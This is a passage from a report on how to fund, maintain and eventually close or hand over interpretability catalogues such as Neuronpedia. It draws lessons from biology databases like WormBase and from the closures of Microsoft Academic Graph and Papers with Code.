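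The Global Biodata Coalition announced in March that the European Commission had given it €5 million over five years. The coalition's secretariat is now at EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute, which runs core databases, and officials from the institute and the Commission are interim co-chairs of the coalition's board. This arrangement is convenient, but it makes the coalition look more European than global, which is another risk listed in its strategy.

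Interpretability's funders could probably agree faster because there are only a handful of them. They would gain little from drawing up a list of core catalogues, like the coalition's list of core databases, unless they also promised money for the catalogues on it.

### Six possible maintainers

The table compares the candidates on four criteria. A maintainer needs funding for more than a year or two, and people who can tell when an entry is wrong. It should also be able to publish findings that embarrass the company behind a model, and to pass the data to someone else if the catalogue closes.

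| Maintainer | Money horizon | Expertise | Independence from the models' makers | Ability to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | Potentially long, but managers can end it at any time | Highest for its own models | None for its own models | Easy for public models, difficult for closed ones |
| Small nonprofit | Months to a few years | High | Partial if AI companies fund it | Good if code and data are public |
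| University or library | Three to five years for a research group, longer for a library | High in a research group, low in a library | Usually high | Good for files, weaker for a working site |
| Public institute | Several years or more | It would have to hire or borrow specialists | High | Good, with permanent staff |
| File-hosting platform | As long as the host keeps the service | None on the contents | Varies | Excellent for files |
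| International consortium | As long as its members' grants | High if research groups belong | High if AI companies don't control it | Good if each member has a full copy |

An **AI laboratory** has the necessary computers and the people who know its models best. For a closed model, no one else can make or repair the pages. Companies can maintain catalogues for a long time when doing so helps their business. New England Biolabs runs REBASE, a database of enzymes that cut DNA, and sells these enzymes to scientists who use the database. An AI company has less reason to maintain pages about a model it has retired, and there is little public record of OpenAI's Microscope since its launch. A laboratory also controls what outsiders see. OpenAI's viewer showed only a small fraction of the features in its GPT-4 autoencoder. A laboratory could reduce both problems by giving the data to an outside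 organisation and paying it to run the site. For closed models, it would have to let those data leave the company.

A **small nonprofit** such as Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, can cover models from competing companies and does not have to convince a larger host that the catalogue matters. Phoenix Bioinformatics, another nonprofit, has run TAIR. The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, where life scientists post papers before peer review, have also moved to a dedicated nonprofit, openRxiv (Sever, in *The Story behind the Science*). But a nonprofit with a few staff can lose its funding or its main engineer within months. Neuronpedia also takes money from AI companies whose models it describes, though others can check the entries because its data are public.

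A fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that lends a project its tax-exempt status and its legal and financial framework, can make a small project more stable. Sponsorship reduces the project's paperwork, but the project still has to raise its own money. In 2025, the Smithsonian Institution announced that it would stop hosting the Biodiversity Heritage Library's administration, which it had supported for more than 20 years. The Council on Library and Information Resources became the library's fiscal sponsor, and the library began its first public fundraising campaign.

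**Universities and their libraries** have both specialists and long experience of preserving records. WormAtlas, which has tens of thousands of anatomical images, moved from the Albert Einstein College of Medicine to the University of Illinois. Nate Schroeder, a professor of crop sciences there, directed the move and consulted the library's data service. An interpretability group could make a similar arrangement with its own library.

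A university's commitment may last only as long as one professor's interest, and its shared services are easy to cut. In *Who Will Keep Research Data Infrastructure Open and Running?* (Issues in Science and Technology), Jennifer Gibson and Kaitlin Thaney, who have both run open research services, describe how universities withdraw $5,000 here and $50,000 there. These cuts are small for each university but together can cripple a service. A library is still a sound choice for storing copies, because storage costs little and doesn't require anyone to judge whether an explanation of a neuron is correct.

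A **public institute** usually has funding secured for the longest time. In October 2026 the European Commission granted €57 million to three resources at EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute and its partners (Allueva y Álava, 2026, *European Commission grants €57 million to critical open data resources*). UniProt's share is €30 million, about twice the annual budget that Gabella and colleagues reported in 2018. A permanent line in a government's budget may be steadier still. In 2018, *AgBioData consortium recommendations for sustainable genomics and genetics databases for agriculture* found that databases with such a line at the US Department of Agriculture had the most stable support of any in the consortium. These databases typically cover valuable crops such as maize, so they also have a large industry behind them. Reiser and colleagues note that in Attwood's sample from 1997, the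 databases that died or stagnated tended to depend on grants.

Governments can also withdraw their support, though. In early 2025 the US Agency for International Development suspended access to its health surveys from more than 90 countries. Gibson and Thaney report that an emergency grant from the Gates Foundation restored the existing data, but 23 countries still had surveys that were incomplete or unanalysed. An institute with many member countries is less exposed to one government's decisions. The larger obstacle for interpretability is that an institute would have to accept a small, young field and find people who understand it. It might not need to hire them all. *Managing the life cycle of a portfolio of open data resources* reports that the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics works inside the country's main academic institutions and brings together about 800 scientists. An AI institute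 could likewise pay for upkeep while the specialists stay in their own laboratories.

**File-hosting platforms** such as Hugging Face are the quickest option. They already hold interpretability datasets, and anyone can download a copy. Storage is also cheap at scale. Dryad, a nonprofit data repository, has more than 50 million files and an annual budget below $2 million, or less than 4 cents per file. But a platform's staff don't correct labels or answer questions about neurons. A company can also change its terms, and an account holder can delete the files. Keeping a second copy in a public repository such as Zenodo, where TAIR already deposits its data, removes most of the risk to the files, but someone still has to maintain the entries.

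An **international consortium** can draw on several countries' money and expertise. UniProt is a partnership of three institutes. But a consortium is still vulnerable if most of its funding comes from one source. FlyBase had teams in two countries, and nearly all of them depended on one grant at Harvard. Consortia can also be slow to decide, as the coalition's pilots suggest. Both problems are smaller if each member has its own funding and a complete copy of the data, because then no member has to wait for the others in an emergency.

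### The case for community-run organisations

Some scientists want to go further and stop relying on any single country. The Transmitter's opinion essay *Science must step away from nationally managed infrastructure* proposes new organisations, run by scientific communities across as many countries as possible. Their data and services would overlap, so researchers could use the others if one failed or came under political pressure. The essay suggests that a coalition of university libraries could lead the work. Harvard's Public Data Project is already researching an international data infrastructure. The Library Innovation Lab's page *Who Will Steward Humanity’s Public Data?* (2026) describes a September 2026 talk on the subject.

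The essay does not treat Europe as a safe alternative to the United States, noting that in 2007 the European Union was about to require open-access publishing but weakened the plan after industry lobbying. It also recommends open licences for code and data, so that others can quickly start a replacement if a service is compromised.

Simple probability shows how much overlapping copies could help. Suppose each custodian has a chance *q* of lapsing within five years, and the custodians fail independently. The chance that all *k* of them lapse is

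*P* = *q*^*k*.

At the yearly loss of 7.4% from Attwood's sample, *q* is about 32%. Two custodians would both lapse about 10% of the time, and three about 3% of the time. Now suppose there is also a chance *c* that one event stops all of them, such as the loss of a shared funder. Then

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*k*.

If *c* is 10%, the risk with three custodians rises from 3% to 13%, and adding more custodians cannot bring it below 10%. Three copies that depend on the same foundation are therefore much less safe than they look. This supports the essay's emphasis on different countries, and for interpretability, different funders are equally important.

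The proposal's weakness is the cost of running everything several times. By the essay's own account, most scientists have neither the skills nor the inclination to build infrastructure. Duplicating files is affordable, since one copy of Neuronpedia's 5 terabytes costs about $1,200 a year at the storage price in the model budget. But a second working site would need another engineer, at $90,000 or more. Interpretability researchers could therefore spread copies of their data over several countries now, but they probably can't afford several full catalogues of the same models.

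### Public support for interpretability

The main public investment in shared tools for interpretability is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US project led by Northeastern University. The National Science Foundation awarded it $9 million in 2024. NDIF runs large open models on shared GPUs. Researchers write experiments with NNsight, a free software library, and send them to NDIF, which returns the internal activity they requested. They can also change that activity and observe the effect on the model's output, so a student without expensive hardware can study a model too large for one computer.

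NDIF's award is 36 times the yearly budget that Neuronpedia requested in 2024, but it pays for a different service, live computation. NDIF has no duty to keep a page for each feature, correct labels or preserve links. It could take over running models for a catalogue's visitors, but that is only a small part of the model budget.

The award is also temporary, and NSF may not pay for upkeep once it ends, as happened with TAIR. A catalogue owner should check the award's end date in NSF's online database before making the site depend on NDIF.

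No government AI institute or AI laboratory seems to have publicly committed to maintaining an interpretability catalogue for the long term. Anthropic and OpenAI have supported Neuronpedia, and OpenAI has worked with it on data, but a grant or a joint release doesn't oblige a company to pay for the site in five years. The Global Biodata Coalition can't help either, because its remit is biological data.

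Public money may still fund interpretability researchers who use a catalogue without funding the catalogue itself. Gibson and Thaney call this "adjacent" support and found that, for open research services, it is far larger than direct support. Even when funders pay for the services directly, 65% of the money goes to research and development, although the services more often need money for routine operation. A funder could correct this in interpretability by letting applicants budget for a contribution to the catalogues they use.

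### Dividing the work

None of the six candidates scores well on every criterion, but one organisation doesn't have to do everything. For example, different organisations can handle archiving and curation, much as biology has separate repositories and knowledgebases. The costs below come from the model budget earlier in this report.

| Job | Suitable organisation | Yearly cost | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
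| Running the website | Small nonprofit, perhaps with a fiscal sponsor | $127,000–211,000, including the engineer | Others rebuild the site from the archive |
| Labels, corrections and user support | The nonprofit and university research groups | $36,000 | The entries freeze |
| Live computation | NDIF or an AI laboratory | $4,400–29,000 | Stored pages remain readable |
| Archiving each release | A university library and a public repository in another country | $2,400 for two copies | The other copy remains |
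| Holding the web address | The fiscal sponsor or library | Very little | Links break |

Sharing the work among several partners can make a catalogue more fragile if it needs all of them to keep running. FlyBase's teams depended on one another in this way. If a site needs three partners, and each independently has a 68% chance of lasting five years, the chance that all three last is 0.68³, or about 31%, compared with 68% for a single maintainer with the same odds.

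The partners should therefore be replaceable. The website should work without live computation, and its software should let the owner switch to another supplier. The archive should contain the code, explanations and documentation as well as the activations, so that someone outside the project could rebuild the pages. Whoever holds the web address should be able to redirect it without the nonprofit's help, in case its only engineer has left.

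A division like this protects the data cheaply, but it does not reduce the largest cost. If outside partners paid for all the live computation and storage, the nonprofit would save only 4% to 11% of the budget. It would still have to find between $168,000 and $256,000 a year, mostly to pay people.

Five funders could cover this with $34,000 to $51,000 each. They could agree a budget on a rolling three-year basis, as members of the Global Biodata Coalition do. Each year they would extend the commitment by one year, so the catalogue would usually have at least two years' warning before the money ran out. If one funder left, the catalogue would lose a fifth of its income, much less than the 90% that FlyBase lost.

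## Closing a catalogue or handing it over

Even a catalogue with several funders may eventually close, and its owner must then decide what happens to the data, the links and the unfinished work. WormBase, the database for the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, planned its closure in unusual detail. It published its last release in November 2025, kept the old website online, and moved its curators' work to a shared successor, the Alliance of Genome Resources. Technology companies did less to help two catalogues they owned, and the data survived mainly because anyone was free to copy it.

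### The cuts that led to a merger

The Alliance grew out of an attempt to save money. In May 2015 the US National Human Genome Research Institute told the leaders of the databases it funded to cover part of their costs from other sources by 2020. Its director, Eric Green, said the institute was not a "good long-term home" for them, according to the American Society for Cell Biology (ASCB).

A year later the institute announced cuts to the yeast, fly, worm, zebrafish and mouse databases. Nature News reported that the institute would gradually reduce its support by 30–40%, starting in 2017. That would have taken between $5.3 million and $7 million a year from the $17.6 million the databases shared. The institute also gave their leaders several months to propose how to combine some of the databases' features, and wanted to merge their administration completely within a few years. It argued that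 merging would also help researchers, who had to learn five websites to compare one gene across the five species.

Scientists objected to the cuts more than to the merger. The Genetics Society of America helped them write an open letter to the director of NIH, which eventually drew 11,078 signatures. The signers supported combining parts of the databases but wanted each one to keep enough money for its own species. They pointed out that NIH spent more than $5 billion a year on research with these organisms and less than $20 million, or under 0.4% of that, on the databases. WormBase's *Please support Model Organism Databases (MODs)* (2016) warned that the cuts would affect the work of extracting findings from papers and annotating the worm's genome. Shared software can't replace either kind of work.

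The letter did not protect WormBase's budget. Sternberg, Van Auken and colleagues (2024) report in *WormBase 2024* that by 2024 funding was less than half its 2010 level. They did not adjust for inflation, so the real fall was larger. Part of the fall may have come before 2016. They concluded that WormBase could not sustain its level of service alone.

### Shared software, separate curators

The institute set up the Alliance in September 2016 with the five databases above, one for the rat, and the Gene Ontology. A frog database, Xenbase, joined in 2022. *Updates to the Alliance of Genome Resources central infrastructure* (2024) describes how the members divide the work. A central team builds and runs the software, while each database keeps its own curators to read papers and answer questions from researchers who study its species. Sharing the software saves the members money on servers and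 programming.

Combining the data is slow because the databases organise it differently. For each kind of data, curators from all the members first agree which of their categories mean the same thing. They then match the fields within each category and write a shared definition that programs can read. Each database submits files that follow the definition, which the central system checks before loading.

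Some of these agreements change how people search. For example, WormBase had a separate category for transgenes, which are pieces of DNA that researchers insert into an animal. Other members of the Alliance treated transgenes as altered versions of genes, and the Alliance adopted that approach. Worm researchers who look up many transgenes at once may now have to start from a different category.

Merging two interpretability catalogues would raise the same problem. Neuroscope's passages, for example, are at least eight times as long as those used for a typical Neuronpedia page. A combined list of the passages that most activate a neuron would be misleading unless each passage were labelled with its length and source.

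### WormBase's last release

On July 23, 2025, WormBase announced that it would close, and Alliance of Genome Resources' *Final Release of WormBase* (2025) passed the news on to the successor's users. The last release, WS298, came out four months later. WormBase's announcement was inconsistent about the release date, giving October in its text and the end of November in its schedule.

| WormBase's promise | Evidence of delivery |
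|---|---|
| Final release by the end of November 2025 | Released on November 27, 2025 |
| An archived website with critical fixes only | Online, with a notice that updates have ended |
| A running copy of ACeDB, the old database engine, until at least June 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Backups in ACeDB's own format and in XML, a common text format | Partly confirmed in July 2026 |
| The whole website saved as HTML (readable pages) and JSON (structured text for programs) | Unconfirmed |
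| Links from selected pages to the matching Alliance pages | Unconfirmed, though the home page directs users to the Alliance |
| Continued curation | Continues through the Alliance, according to the home page |

The notice on the archived WormBase site is a good model. In a few lines, it gives the release number and date, states that only essential maintenance will continue, and directs readers to the Alliance for current data (WormBase, 2025). Further down, though, the same page still includes a request to cite WormBase to ensure its "continued development".

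Old functions have survived too. WormBase still had its "Tree Display" in April 2026, according to *What's in a (gene) name?*, a blog post by someone who helped design the site's gene identifiers. This view shows a gene's full record, including version history that staff entered when they introduced the identifiers in 2004.

The most useful independent test of the backups comes from the Liu lab, a research group that copied 14 WormBase files to Hugging Face on July 26, 2026. All 14 files were intact, but the lab ran into several problems:

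- The address with the release number in it returned an access error. Only the address for the "current" release worked.
- WormBase's site blocked automated downloads of the ACeDB backups, so someone had to fetch them through a browser.
- One backup with an XML file name was in ACeDB's own format, and a program that trusted the name would fail to read it.
- In the file on the effects of mutations, 72% of the 439,924 rows record that a gene does *not* have a particular effect. A newcomer who overlooked the column marking these rows would read most of the file backwards.

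None of these problems destroyed data, and experienced staff could explain each one in an email. They matter more for an archive because those staff may no longer be available. The blocked downloads are probably the most serious, since they make it harder for libraries and web archives to make their own copies.

### What the Alliance has not replaced

Critics of the 2016 plan warned that a merger would lose data specific to each species. WormBase's case suggests such data are more likely to stop being updated than to disappear. In 2024 the Alliance had only some of WormBase's types of data, and only some of the fields within each type. Sternberg and colleagues listed several that were missing, including antibodies, most effects of switching genes off, and information about laboratories. They expected to move everything in about two years.

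The move was not complete when WormBase announced its closure in July 2025. WormBase promised special attention to data that only worm researchers have, such as the ancestry of each cell in the animal's body, and said that anything the Alliance of Genome Resources could not yet display would remain on the archived site. Readers can therefore still find these data there, but nobody updates them. WormBase's *New Alliance version released* also warned of missing data when the Alliance reached version 7.5.0. The Alliance has since released version 9.0.0, with fresh data from its members, but no public list shows which WormBase data it still lacks.

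Even data that move successfully may become less convenient to use. For example, the Alliance summarises gene functions under broad headings that suit all its species, and Sternberg and colleagues acknowledge that these headings are not tuned to worms. They also expect a shared system to add features for one group of users more slowly, because the other members have to agree, though they hope a larger team will compensate.

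Ambros, Chalfie and colleagues (2025) report in *From nematode to Nobel* that after the merger WormBase will keep its name and continue to curate data and work with worm researchers inside the Alliance. This continued work is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement, because other databases depend on it. For example, RefSeq, a standard reference collection of genetic sequences, takes its worm genome from WormBase.

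The merger has not removed the financial risk, because the Alliance depends largely on the same institute that cut its members' budgets. The ASCB later reported that NIH's budget request for 2020 included a 14.5% cut to the programme that supports the Alliance. The Alliance also needs its members to keep paying their curators. FlyBase's (2026) appeal to fly labs, for example, is meant partly to keep new data flowing into the Alliance. The yeast database has relied on the same institute for 32 years. *The Saccharomyces Genome Database*, a 2026 history of that database, treats the Alliance as only one route to stability and also suggests an endowment, a consortium of funders, and paid services for companies.

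### Two catalogues that companies closed

Microsoft Academic Graph was a catalogue of more than 200 million scholarly publications, with their authors, institutions and citations. In May 2021 Microsoft announced that it would retire the service at the end of the year. OurResearch, a small nonprofit, built a replacement called OpenAlex and launched it in January 2022.

OpenAlex could start from Microsoft's data because the licence let anyone reuse them with attribution. It kept Microsoft's number for each paper and put a "W" in front, so people who had stored the old numbers could convert them by adding the letter. OurResearch did not inherit Microsoft's system for finding new publications on the web, so it had to build its own, using open sources such as Crossref, which registers DOIs for many journals. OurResearch already had experience with this kind of data from running Unpaywall, a database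 of free copies of papers.

Papers with Code linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked models by their benchmark results. Meta, which had owned it since 2019, closed it in July 2025 with little warning. Its data had long been available to download under an open licence, and copies of the code links, benchmark tables and method descriptions are now on Hugging Face. Hugging Face also worked with Meta on a replacement, Trending Papers, which lists recent papers with their code but did not at first continue the leaderboards. Links to individual leaderboards stopped working, which makes older papers that cite them harder to check.

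| Catalogue | Notice | What the successor received | What stopped or froze |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormBase | Four months | Data, curators and an existing community | Data types the Alliance doesn't have |
| Microsoft Academic Graph | About eight months | Data and identifiers | Microsoft's own system for finding papers |
| Papers with Code | Little | Reusable data and many of the users | Leaderboard updates and links to entries |

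An open licence helped in all three cases by permitting others to take over, but a successor still needs the will, money and skills to do it. WormBase had the strongest successor because its funder had spent nine years building one. OpenAlex shows that a nonprofit can take over within months if the data are open and new entries can come from public sources. The benchmark tables of Papers with Code were harder to continue because people had to keep reading papers and entering results.

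### Preparing early: Neuronpedia's open release

Neuronpedia published its code and more than 4 terabytes of data on March 31, 2025, while it was still growing. According to Lin, the release covered over 60 million features and similar items, with more than 50 million explanations and 3 billion activation records. Anyone can set up a private or public copy of the site, load the data and add their own, so a successor could begin work without asking permission or waiting for the staff to prepare an export.

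Lin thought the biggest risk of the release was that outsiders would find the code too poorly documented or organised to use. At launch, the tools for exporting and importing data were unfinished, and Lin still planned to write automated tests for all the site's services. These tests would be important to a successor, who needs to know whether a repair has broken something else.

| Layer | What the release preserves | What it does not preserve |
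|---|---|---|
| Data | Public features, explanations and sampled activations | Anything added after the last copy |
| Identifiers and links | The names and numbers inside the files | The web addresses in published papers |
| Website | The code | Hosting, security updates and control of the domain |
| Live computation | The code for the server | GPUs and someone to pay for them |
| People | Some of their knowledge, as documentation | Curation, support and judgement about errors |

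Even the data layer is less complete than its size suggests. It has three billion activation records for 60 million features, an average of about 50 per feature, but the feature for image dimensions described earlier was active on roughly 4,700 tokens. To study the activations that were not recorded, a researcher would have to run the model again, which requires the exact model, autoencoder and text.

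The public data are also on Neuronpedia's cloud storage, where its staff upload new datasets for other researchers. If the project stopped paying for that storage, the official download would disappear along with the website, leaving only the copies other people had made. Developers can also connect their own copies of Neuronpedia to a public demonstration database, and these copies would stop working properly if the database went offline.

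### A closing procedure

The owner of an interpretability catalogue should complete steps 1 to 5 while it is still running well. These steps are useful even if the catalogue never closes, and they become much harder once staff start to leave. The closing reserve in the model budget is meant for the remaining work.

1. **Put an open licence on every part.** The code, explanations, activations and images may have different owners. The Liu lab found that WormBase had given up its rights in its own data, while the Gene Ontology files required attribution, so it listed the terms for each part separately. In an interpretability catalogue, the text or photographs that activate a neuron often come from someone else's dataset. If the owner can't license them, the export should include their positions in the original dataset so that others can find them again.

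2. **Record exact versions.** A name such as "GPT-2 small" isn't enough to reproduce a feature page. The record should identify the model file, the layer and place in the network, the autoencoder file, the program that splits text into tokens, and the dataset. For each written explanation, it should also give the model that wrote it, the instructions that model received and the date. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, lets a reader confirm that two files are identical even if someone has renamed one of them.

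3. **Export everything and test the export.** Save the database in a common format and the pages as plain HTML. At an illustrative 50 kilobytes a page, 60 million pages would take up 3 terabytes and cost about $720 a year to store. Then ask someone outside the project to download the files with a script, rebuild the site, and compare a random sample of entries with the originals. If *n* entries all match, the share of faulty ones is, with 95% confidence, below

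   *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

Checking 300 entries without finding an error would put the share of entries with errors below about 1%. The export should also include working notes. When the biologist John White gave WormAtlas thousands of old microscope images of worms, the shipment included hundreds of pages of notes. Researchers have since reanalysed the images and made new findings about the worm's nervous system, as Ambros and colleagues describe.

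4. **Make the identifiers permanent.** Each entry needs an identifier that does not depend on the website's address, and nobody should ever reuse an old one. WormBase designed its 2004 gene identifiers to record when genes appeared, merged, split or were removed. A retrained autoencoder likewise needs a new name, because its feature 30580 will probably have nothing to do with the old one. The owner can also get a DOI for each full release, so that papers can cite the exact data they used.

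5. **Deposit copies outside the host.** At least one copy should be with an organisation that has a different funder and, preferably, is in another country. Worm researchers already do this with living material. Their strain collection in Minnesota keeps frozen samples in two buildings, and a complete third copy is in Colorado in case of a disaster. General repositories limit the size of deposits, so a catalogue of several terabytes may need a special agreement. If space is short, the explanations and version records should go first.

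6. **Find a successor and agree on its duties.** The agreement should specify who will pay for storage, answer questions, correct errors and control the web address, and for how long. It should also name a second organisation that will take the data if the successor closes. Where possible, the successor should run the catalogue for a few months while the old staff are still available. If nobody wants to maintain it, a library may still agree to keep a frozen copy.

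7. **Give at least six months' notice.** WormBase gave four, but its users had known about the Alliance for years. Doctoral students may need longer to finish an analysis. The notice should list what will stop and on what date, and the owner should send it to known users and to anyone whose software depends on the site. It may also bring offers of help. One researcher responded to WormBase's announcement by volunteering to help maintain it.

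8. **Redirect each link to its matching entry.** Sending every visitor to the successor's home page leaves them to search for the entry, and they may pick the wrong version. An interpretability catalogue can often avoid this with one rule, because its addresses follow a pattern of model, layer and feature number. The same rule can redirect all 32,768 features of an autoencoder. Where the successor has no matching entry, the link should lead to the archived page. Somebody must also keep renewing the domain, which usually costs less than $20 a year. If it expires, a stranger can buy it and put anything at the addresses in old papers.

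9. **Leave a page that explains what happened.** It should give the closing date, the reason, the last release, the location of every copy, the licence and a contact at the successor. It should also list what is missing and any traps in the files, like the negative results in WormBase's data. The owner should put the same text in the code repository and with each deposited copy, since many readers will arrive there without ever seeing the old home page.

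An owner who has only a week, as may happen when a company cancels a project, should start with the licence, then copy the explanations and version records to an outside repository and post a short notice. Other people can rebuild most of the rest later, but they can't legally republish material whose owner has reserved all rights.
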